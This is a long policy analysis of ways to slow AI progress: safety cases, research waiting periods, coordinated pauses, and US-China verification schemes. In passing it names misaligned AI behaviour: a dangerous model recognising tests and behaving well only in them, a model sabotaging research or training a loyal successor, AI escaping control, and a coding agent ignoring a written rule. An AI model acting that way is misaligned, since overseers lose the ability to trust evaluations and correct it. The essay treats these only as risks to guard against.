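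A rough calculation shows why test recognition matters. Suppose assessors initially see a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. To lower that to 1%, they need evidence about 25 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Now suppose a dangerous model recognises half the tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in the rest. If a safe model always passes, one good result is only twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 11%. Five such results would be enough if they were independent, but they wouldn't be if the model recognised the same features in every test.

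When evidence is this weak, the rule's effect depends heavily on what happens when a safety case is unconvincing. If work always had to halt, the rule might amount to an indefinite pause, and Westover lists the danger of pausing too long among his lesser objections. He thinks it more likely that companies would press for approval, assessors would have no agreed standard to apply, and dangerous work would continue with official approval. He would restrict research compute or the use of new models now, while developing a science of risk assessment.

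### What changed between August and November

The two posts disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The August proposals already warned that companies would pressure assessors, that a safety-case rule would take longer to prepare, and that a bad version could crowd out better rules. They favored a good safety-case rule over a compute limit, while Westover prefers a compute limit to the kind of safety-case rule he expects in practice.

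The group had also become more worried about running out of time. In August its members disagreed about whether aggressive slowing should start immediately, and their median forecasts for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. By November they thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, which makes a rule that needs years of preparation much less attractive. Westover also cites the attack on Hugging Face and embarrassing security failures at AI companies as enough evidence that developing AI at full speed is unsafe. Lifland wrote on 1 December that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement.

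Amodei still favors judging models by their risks. He wants a law that requires companies to assess the risk before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and that lets the government block either step if the danger is unacceptable. He wants a clear administrative process so that officials can't make these decisions secretly or arbitrarily. Unlike Westover's target, his proposal covers training as well as use, and its risk assessments would include security. He would also add a waiting period, so he isn't relying on safety cases alone.

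Mowshowitz supports the assessments but doubts they would stop a company that wanted to get around them. He can't see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and keeps another for its real decisions. Lifland expects any decision to block a model to be contested, because people know so little about how to measure these risks. He still wants the government to have that power, because he thinks trusting companies to judge their own risks is worse.

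The deeper disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligent AI safely. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that even an extra year or two would help a great deal. If he is right, assessors might soon be able to tell a good safety case from a bad one. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI helping with the safety research. On his view, an honest assessor would have to keep refusing permission for most of that time, while the companies kept asking for it.

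## Waiting periods before new models are used or released

A waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe. This makes it much easier to apply than a safety case, but it also means that a dangerous model can be used or released once the period ends.

The effect of a waiting period on a takeoff depends on whether it delays internal use or release. A delay before internal use keeps a new model from the researchers who are building its successor, so it slows recursive self-improvement. A delay before release keeps the model from customers but not from the company's own researchers, so it mainly affects the company's revenue, the public, and rivals who learn from released models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count release delays as pacing, because capabilities keep growing just as fast inside the company.

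### The versions on offer

Under an experimental rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt, as Tech Trenches notes. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation.

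Amodei proposes a law that would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei presents the wait as a way to distinguish among a wide range of activities. He calls some of them mundane, such as using models to filter data and to make their chips' calculations more efficient, which AI companies have done for years. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors, generation after generation, without human involvement or understanding.

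The AI Futures Project suggests about nine months, and its rule would cover any AI that conducts or assists AI research.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Amodei's proposed law | AI Futures Project's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first | about 9 months |
| Models that must wait | those that advance the frontier | frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | all models used in AI research |
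| What they may not do | research to improve future models' capabilities | enhance the capabilities of future frontier models | conduct or assist AI research |
| Who imposes it | Anthropic | US law | US government |

The longest wait, nine months, is also meant to guard against a model that might become able to sabotage research or train its successor to be loyal to it. Such a model would have no part in AI research until nine months after its training, and by then people might have noticed something wrong with it.

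The AI Futures Project also considered a ceiling on the measured capability of models used in research. If the ceiling never rose, the loop would eventually stop, because later models couldn't contribute to research at all. The group thinks one country could keep a fixed ceiling only if it was fairly high, presumably because developers elsewhere would go on using better models.

### Deciding which models have to wait

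Anthropic's rule and Amodei's proposed law cover only models that are better than earlier ones, so someone has to decide how much better a model must be before it has to wait. If a law set the threshold at 5 points on the Epoch index, a company could finish four successive 4-point updates and use each one immediately. Its researchers would gain 16 points without waiting, which is the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed a wait. The second update would then be 8 points ahead and would have to wait.

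Anthropic counts the waiting period from the end of training, but a model can be useful before then, so a careful rule would also cover partly trained versions. The nine-month rule could be too strict if every small repair counted as new training, because a company that fixed a fault in an old model then couldn't use that model for nine months.

Under all three versions, researchers could still learn from how a new model was trained. If a new method worked well, they could use it in the next training run the same day. They would only have to do without the new model's help.

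### Checking how companies use their models

Anthropic's rule exempts safety work, and the company itself decides which projects qualify. The developer who writes Tech Trenches compares this to the written rules he gives his coding agents. One agent twice ignored a rule he had written in capital letters, and he now trusts only restrictions built into the code. Anthropic could build in such a restriction, for example by locking capabilities researchers out of a new model for 14 days and logging everyone else's use of it.

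An outside evaluator could then read the logs. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. But evaluators would need to see what people were asking the model to do, and Mowshowitz says they still lack the full access that AI companies promised.

In the AI Futures Project's version, auditors would review a model's activity to decide whether it counted as AI research. The group thinks this is feasible with some practice. It would like exemptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to get around. Dropping them would hinder safety research, because researchers would have to study new systems with the help of nine-month-old ones.

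One way to prevent abuse of an exemption is to combine the waiting period with the publication rule for safety research and ban AI safety research on the rest of a company's computing power.

### How much time the waits would add

Lifland reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's simulation for the two shorter waits:

| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
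|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental model improvement. Lifland calls the second assumption generous, since a law that covered only large improvements would have less effect. The 14-day estimates assume Anthropic keeps its rule throughout takeoff. All the figures are medians of very wide distributions, so the actual delays could be much shorter or longer.

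Many models would have to wait during a takeoff, but the total delay would be only about one or two waiting periods, because research continues with older models during each wait. Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster. In a 14-day wait, researchers do 14 days' work at the old speed. The same work would have taken about 9.3 days with the new model, so the wait sets them back by about 4.7 days. If six models in a row each bring the same gain, the total delay is 28 days, although the six waits add up to 84 days.

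More generally, if a new model makes research *r* times as fast, a wait of *W* days causes a delay of:

*W* × (1 − 1/*r*)

If the new model doesn't help with research, *r* is 1 and the delay is zero. The delay approaches the full waiting period only if researchers can do almost nothing without the model.

For a given total speedup, the number of models has little effect on the delay. Six gains of 50% make research about 11 times as fast. If the company reached the same speed through twelve gains of about 22% each, the twelve waits would delay it by 31 days instead of 28. With ever smaller gains, the delay approaches 34 days, which is the length of the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of the total speedup. By this formula, the delay is twice the waiting period when research becomes about seven times as fast. The simulation is more complicated, but the formula shows why its estimates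 are so far below the number of models multiplied by the wait.

### Häggström's objection

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI from taking control after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would then give everyone 84 more days to live. He considers even this optimistic, because it assumes that research stops completely during each wait and that as many as six generations may be left.

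The simulation supports him on the size of the delay, since its estimate of four weeks is only a third of his figure. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. That is close to the modelling result, since adding four weeks to an 18-month takeoff is like slowing from 90 km/h to about 86. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would be like slowing to between 70 and 75.

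Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic has better options, including giving up the project altogether. He acknowledges that Amodei wants a longer wait for everyone, but objects that Anthropic won't adopt one without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. If a rival took the lead, a longer wait at Anthropic alone would gain less time than his argument suggests, though it would still delay Anthropic's own models.

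Lifland also thinks companies should do far more, but he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. For example, Anthropic could find out how often staff ask for exceptions and whether they can separate safety work from capabilities work. It could also compare its researchers' progress before and after they get access to a new model, which would give useful evidence of the strength of the research loop. But two weeks is short for such a comparison, and outsiders would learn little unless Anthropic published the results.

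### Why the rule matters more in a fast takeoff

A waiting period has more effect when each new model speeds up research more, and when new models arrive more often. The next table compares two hypothetical companies. Each has just finished a new model and needs to build six more, and every model takes 180 days' work at the original research speed. Once researchers can use a new model, it makes research 10% faster at one company and 50% faster at the other.

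| Waiting period | Added time if each model makes research 10% faster | Added time if each model makes research 50% faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (takes 784 days) | 0 (takes 328 days) |
| 14 days | 8 days | 28 days |
| 75 days | 41 days | 131 days |
| 9 months (270 days) | 128 days | 332 days |

The nine-month wait makes the slow company take 16% longer and the fast company take twice as long. By the end, the fast company's researchers are using a model three generations old. Their work goes 3.4 times as fast as it did originally, but it would have gone 11.4 times as fast with the newest model.

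Even so, the nine-month wait adds only about 11 months at the fast company. Six such waits in a row would take four and a half years, but long waits overlap because the company finishes new models while earlier ones are still in their waiting periods.

This gives the rule an unusual political advantage. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, because they would expect it to hardly slow progress. People who expect a fast takeoff would support it because they would expect it to slow progress a lot. But even if the doubters are right, engineers would have to work with older coding tools, and companies would have to pay for the audits.

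Even in a fast takeoff, a waiting period would slow progress less if chips had become the bottleneck, because researchers would lose less by using an old model.

### Who gets a new model first

Companies usually have their newest models before anyone else does. A long enough waiting period could reverse that, at least for AI research. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and normally needs three months to prepare it for release.

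| Rule | Use in capabilities research | Public release | Who has it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 January | 1 April | researchers, by 3 months |
| 14-day wait | 15 January | 1 April | researchers, by 2.5 months |
| 90-day wait | 1 April | 1 April | both on the same day |
| 9-month wait | 1 October | 1 April | the public, by 6 months |
| 6-month release delay only | 1 January | 1 October | researchers, by 9 months |

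With the nine-month wait, customers could use the model for six months before the company's researchers could use it to build its successor. The AI Futures Project thinks this would help society respond. In those six months, security teams could use the model to find flaws in their software, and governments could see how it affected jobs.

The public would get access first only if the company chose to release the model promptly. It might hesitate, because developers not covered by the rule could immediately use the model for their own AI research while the company's staff still had to use a weaker one. Small American developers might be exempt, and foreign ones would be outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

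### How holding back releases affects money

Holding back a model when competitors don't can be expensive, as Anthropic learned early. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, and Amodei decided to keep testing the model instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, and the race Amodei had hoped not to trigger began anyway.

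If every company had to hold back its models, none would lose customers to the others, but all would earn money later. Suppose a company's revenue would normally triple every year. If all its products came out six months later, its revenue on any given date would be what it would have been six months earlier without the delay, or about 42% less.

Lower revenue could eventually slow research. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors pay for more computing power one step at a time. If so, a release delay makes them wait longer to see how much the last step earned. By Epoch's estimate of lead times, a compulsory six-month delay would lengthen the wait about as much as a threefold increase in computing power would.

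This effect might come too late to matter much for takeoff. A data center takes one to two years to build, so a fall in revenue at the start of an 18-month takeoff would mostly reduce the supply of chips near the end of the takeoff or afterwards. Companies have also signed contracts for years of computing power, and investors might keep funding them if they could see strong unreleased models. Better methods and the skills of existing staff don't depend directly on sales of the newest model.

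A release delay could even speed up research in the short run. A company that isn't yet serving its new model to customers may have spare chips, which it can use to run experiments and AI workers unless a rule prevents this.

### The gap between internal and public models

ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, and estimates that this adds about two months to the American lead over Chinese developers. This delay also makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast AI is advancing. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped with Claude Mythos but otherwise continued at its old rate, an argument that fails once internal models are included.

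A release delay would widen the gap between the models a company has and the models the public can use, and a delay of the same length would widen it more as progress sped up. If AI advances twice as fast as before, a company that holds back a model for six months gets as far ahead of the public as it once would have in a year. People outside the company would have less warning of new capabilities, while its researchers, and anyone who stole the model, would have the stronger system throughout the delay.

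There can still be good reasons to delay a release, since a public model that is very good at finding security flaws can help criminals as well as defenders. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic has put the general release of some newer models on hold until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect attempts at misuse. This hold widens the gap between the models the company can use and those the public can use. Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times, and that delay narrows the gap.

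A regulator could link the two kinds of delay by barring a company from using a new model for capabilities research until some time after its public release. The company could then no longer gain a research advantage by keeping the model to itself. But it would have a new reason to hurry its safety tests, because each week of testing before release would also delay its researchers' use of the model by a week.

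## Agreements between companies and between countries

A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and halves its speed. Its rival catches up after 12 months. By then the leader has done only six months' work, so the frontier is six months behind where it would have been, and the rival now sets the pace. Stopping completely would also delay the frontier by six months, but the rival would catch up after six months instead of 12.

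If rivals slow down together, their lead over the best developer outside the agreement limits how much time they can gain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before a developer elsewhere caught up.

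Members also need assurance that the others are complying, and an agreement is easier to sustain when cheating is discovered quickly. In the racing game, where everyone saw cheating within a month, a promise to match a rival could hold if the game had at least a 50% chance of continuing for another month. If cheating went unnoticed for three months, that chance would have to be at least 79%.

### Coordinated pausing

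In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a failed safety test at one company should trigger a pause at all of them. The scheme has five steps:

1. The company or an outside auditor tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
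3. Other developers receive notice of the failure, and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this harder to meet than the original test.

They don't define how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or which models count as similar. If every frontier model counted, one failed test could stop the whole industry, while a definition limited to models with nearly the same design could let most rivals carry on.

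They are also unsure whether companies should stop related research or only stop publishing it. If experiments continued during a pause, it would set progress back by much less than its length, as with Anthropic's pretraining delay.

A pause that also stopped research would lengthen takeoff at the points where models failed tests. Suppose models fail tests three times in the last six months of an 18-month takeoff, and each failure stops research everywhere for two months. Takeoff then lasts 24 months, and all six extra months come when AI is close to its strongest.

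Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with one another, give a single auditor authority over them all, or obey a law. A contract is firmer than a voluntary promise, but a company could break it and pay the penalty. They consider the shared auditor especially promising and think a law should eventually follow. The auditor would run the same tests on everyone's models, warn the other companies, and decide when work could resume. Companies might refuse to give one organisation that much power.

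Companies could also misuse the scheme. A company that had fallen behind might want a model to fail so that it could catch up, and a leader might trigger a pause to hold back its rivals. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent testing and whistleblower protections to guard against this.

### The competition-law problem

Competitors who agree to stop developing products may be breaking the law. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts might not excuse an anticompetitive agreement even if it serves the public.

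They suggest that companies make their commitments separately, without discussing them, and let an auditor pass on news of failed tests. Companies should also avoid restrictions on prices or output that would bring them profit, and shouldn't retaliate against developers that stay out. These precautions might keep a scheme legal, but they would weaken it. Companies that can't discuss terms may end up with promises that don't match, and each will be less sure what the others will do.

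Alaga and Schuett, who aren't competition lawyers, recommend getting a specialist opinion and note that other industries have received exemptions from competition law for matters of public importance. A law requiring every company to pause would avoid most of the problem, because the companies wouldn't be making an agreement among themselves. The same problem is why Amodei says some limits agreed among companies would need government help.

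### What 2026 added

The employee petition described earlier, the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, came out on 28 July. Its signatories ask the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement doesn't commit anyone to using those tools to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026). IFP says the statement gives no specific justification for its claims about how close or how dangerous automated research is.

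Embedded evaluators could do more to build trust between companies. If the same organisation worked inside several companies, it would resemble the shared auditor of the 2023 scheme, but it would have no power to stop anything. It could see which training runs had started, how each company divided its chips, and whether researchers were using a model that was supposed to be off limits.

Giving evaluators access to an AI company would benefit its rivals only if the evaluators could share what they found. This can be difficult. Outsiders could read the conclusion of METR's report on Anthropic, but not most of the evidence behind it. An evaluator checking a pause could reveal much less and still be useful, for example by certifying each month that the company had done no banned training runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators access, but no US law requires them to keep providing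 it.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The statement, the promises about evaluators and the accord do not legally bind any company to slow down.

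### Three designs for countries

Three proposals for an international slowdown all start with the United States and China, but they would hold AI at different levels.

| | Plan A | Treaty proposal | Whole-lab inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits | joint regulation of frontier AI; a pause at the level of a human genius | no training runs above 10²⁴ operations; a ban on research towards superintelligence | limits on AI systems that do AI research on their own; limits on later stages of training |
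| Verification | tracking of 98.5% of chips, using audited sites | monitored data centers; inspectors; interviews with researchers | American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies; chip counts |
| Planned length | superintelligence delayed from 2030 to 2040 | until AI is safe to develop, possibly decades | "many years" |
| Intended takeoff | stretched, with a long stop near the end | does not begin | slower, with people directing research |

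The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal under which neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners and racing ahead.

According to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI still advances quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, both countries pause at models as capable as a human genius and use them for alignment research before deploying millions of them. Much of the extra time therefore comes near the end of takeoff, when AI could help most with safety research but would also do the most harm if it escaped control.

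Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty to stop general AI progress before AI can automate AI research. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² operations and could not exceed 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars.

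Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Governments would lift the restrictions only when AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They might require, for example, that alignment researchers have years of success and agree on which methods work.

Scher and colleagues reject Plan A's central assumption that very capable AI can help make its successors safe. They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the safety problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. If so, a pause at genius level would come too late. But if capable AI can safely help, their treaty would rule out the best tool for safety research and could last decades longer than necessary.

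Their design also depends on acting early. They say that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments must control how companies run models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive checks. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such controls may soon be necessary, if they aren't already.

Choussat and Khoja, of the Center for AI Safety, instead propose that the United States and China each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centers, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. AI systems would help them search the records. Companies already log most of this information for their own purposes.

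Inspectors with this much access could enforce detailed rules, such as limiting how long AI agents work without supervision and stopping AI from starting training runs. They could also check which skills a company was training into its models. Medical progress could continue while automated AI research slowed. Choussat and Khoja think this could delay dangerous AI by many years, but they don't give a schedule or a level at which AI progress would stop.

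### How big a secret project would have to be

A country could cheat by keeping some of its chips off the official list. The next table shows the estimated number of H100 chips needed for a secret three-month training run, using the same computing speed as the earlier estimate for the Transformer. The last column assumes that training efficiency keeps tripling every year.

| Size of run | Chips needed | Price of the chips | Chips for an equally capable model three years later |
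|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 560 | $17 million | 21 |
| 10²⁵ | 5,600 | $170 million | 210 |
| 10²⁶ | 56,000 | $1.7 billion | 2,100 |
| 10²⁷ | 560,000 | $17 billion | 21,000 |

A well-run project might need several times fewer chips, but the largest project in the table would still be hard to hide. If each chip used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, its 560,000 chips would need about 780 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. The smallest project would need less than one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

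Choussat and Khoja propose looking for missing chips by comparing manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips inspectors have seen, then checking satellite images and electricity use. Very few companies make advanced chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose having intelligence agencies and police locate them, because the number of hidden chips matters even if they become a small share of the world's total.

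Tracking 98.5% of chips, the goal in Plan A, could still leave many unaccounted for. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, to take a round number, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000 chips. A single government that controlled all of them could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in under six months.

Whether that would matter depends on what the declared projects were doing. Suppose they used a tenth of their chips to improve capabilities, while the secret project used all of its own. The secret project would then have about 15% as much research compute as the declared projects. By the earlier estimate of how research compute affects speed, it would progress about 4.3 times slower, taking about 13 years to match three years of their progress. Under the treaty, however, the declared projects' capabilities would not advance, so even a slow secret project could eventually overtake them.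 Plan A has the same weakness during its mid-2030s pause.

The secret project would do much better if it could copy other people's methods. Plan A calls for publishing AI research so that no company could hide a dangerous breakthrough, but cheats could read it too. If all efficiency gains were public and efficiency kept tripling each year, a project with 15% of the computing power would trail by less than two years. Plan A therefore aims for most progress to come from larger training runs, which require chips that inspectors can count, and less from new algorithms.

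Inspections could also leak methods. Choussat and Khoja reply that both countries can already steal much of what they want by hacking or recruiting staff. That may be true now, but companies are spending heavily on security, and an agreement that let foreign inspectors read their code would undo part of that work.

### Research that needs few chips

Chip inspectors would probably miss important research on algorithms, since some of it, like the invention of the Transformer, needs very few chips. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year, the treaty's 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after a year and to one chip after two and a half years to keep blocking the same models. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers could eventually be enough to build them.

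A sudden discovery would leave less time to react. One estimate is that the Transformer alone made training about seven times as efficient, a gain equal to nearly two years of normal progress. An approach unlike today's neural networks might need so few chips that tracking chips would be useless.

This is why they would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for signs of secret work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

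These checks might deter most researchers from joining a secret project. They are much less likely to catch every small group, since ideas don't take up space or use electricity that inspectors could detect. Inspectors with access to a whole lab would be more likely to notice new methods inside a company, but they wouldn't see work done at a university or by former staff. A research ban would probably slow the spread of better methods without stopping it, so a treaty meant to last decades would have to become stricter over time.

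### Would governments keep such a deal?

Plan A aims for "trustless" verification. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that verification can show that a country has broken an agreement but can't give it a reason to comply. He adds that both sides would still have to trust the initial chip count, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Many of the necessary systems don't exist yet.

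*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no clear way to settle disagreements before the two countries start destroying each other's most valuable investments. Inspectors might honestly disagree about whether a training run was safe, and a government that expected an attack would have less reason to admit a mistake.

Choussat and Khoja answer the general doubt by pointing out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases and counted nuclear warheads for more than two decades, including during the collapse of the Soviet Union. Both governments wanted to avoid a nuclear war, so they could cooperate without liking each other. If leaders came to see uncontrolled AI as a similar danger, China and the United States would have a shared reason to inspect each other.

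The comparison with nuclear arms control is encouraging about inspections, but the incentive to cheat could be stronger with AI. Hiding a few warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two countries that had thousands, whereas hiding a few months of AI progress during takeoff could change it a great deal if AI was already doing most of the research. An agreement would probably be easier to keep if it began before that point.

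Scher and colleagues admit that governments aren't willing to sign their treaty today. They would begin with information sharing and confidence-building measures, then add stricter limits as political support grew. Starting gradually would also give inspectors practice before cheating became more valuable.

### Abuse of power and lost benefits

A treaty that tracks chips and monitors researchers would give governments new powers over their citizens. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think superintelligence would be more dangerous to freedom, because as few as one to ten people might control it. They propose to limit abuse by keeping the powers narrow, making them transparent and having several countries oversee them.

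Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive fairly soon and obey whoever built it. If progress stalled on its own, governments would have taken on these powers for little benefit. Oversight by several countries also protects citizens poorly when the two most powerful members both want more surveillance.

A long slowdown could also delay new medicines and economic growth. The treaty's exemptions for existing models and specialised systems would preserve some of these benefits, but not those that need a more capable general model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these losses because they put the risk of human extinction at 10% or more. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand could accept every other step in their argument and still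 reject the treaty.

### Preparing without yet slowing

IFP takes the lost benefits seriously and would prepare for a slowdown without starting one. It thinks AI companies are making rapid progress towards automating their research, but that nobody knows how much this will speed up AI development or how dangerous it will be. It therefore favors measures that have little downside or would be useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

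Its 23 recommendations include an annual budget of at least $84 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main AI testing body. The center would help lead a group that develops verification technology and builds test equipment and a data center that outsiders could fully verify. IFP also recommends using the dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways to check compliance.

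Even under the danger thresholds that IFP proposes for later, AI might improve much faster than it does today. In the meantime, the United States would tighten its controls on chips and chipmaking machines to extend its lead. That might give American negotiators more time and bargaining power, but it could also make China less willing to negotiate.

This is a good case for starting work on verification immediately, but a weaker one for waiting to slow down. Supporters of a slowdown would want most of the same tools. Plan A's verification technology would take one to two years to develop, so work that started in January 2027 would finish in 2028 or 2029. If AI fully automated AI research before then, the tools would come too late for the start of takeoff. A slowdown that began before the tools were ready would have to rely on people inspecting companies and chips, as would whole-lab inspections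 and, at first, the treaty. If full automation is still many years away, IFP's approach would avoid slowing down before it is necessary.

### Talks between the United States and China

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued the talks could also give Washington useful information about China's progress and weaknesses.

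In September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China calls them the "AI Dialogue". In official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries promised another exchange by November. The reporting channel could be used to give notice in a coordinated pause, but the countries haven't agreed on which tests would trigger a pause or who would have to stop.

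Before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks there would cover human control, the incident channel and methods for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He added that the agreement wouldn't affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

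The military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would check compliance. Checking would be difficult. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons face severe political obstacles. Large data centers are easier to inspect, but the leaders announced no limits on them.

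That same week, the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries, and China threatened to respond. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research says that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks, because Chinese officials don't know who to deal with in Washington.

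Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and at least one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development. By early December, there appeared to be no public report of a formal November session of the AI dialogue. CNA expected Trump and Xi to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

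## How a US slowdown would affect China's progress

Without an agreement, the United States could still slow down its own AI companies. The usual objection is that Chinese AI is only months behind American AI, and that Chinese developers would keep their present speed whatever the Americans did. A slowdown that delayed American companies by more than their lead would therefore put China ahead, which the objectors consider worse than the dangers of going fast. Amodei accepts much of this. In a passage of his September essay quoted by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead".

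The doubtful step is the one about speed, because Chinese developers owe much of theirs to American companies.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its capabilities index, with a range of four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model to date, about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for Chinese models that anyone can download, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Mozilla, which campaigns for such models, estimates that the best of them trail by 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

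These figures date models by their public release, so they miss the two months or so that ChinaTalk adds for unreleased American models.

A seven-month gap means that Chinese models are now as good as American ones were seven months ago. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown, and it could be much longer. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

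### Drafting

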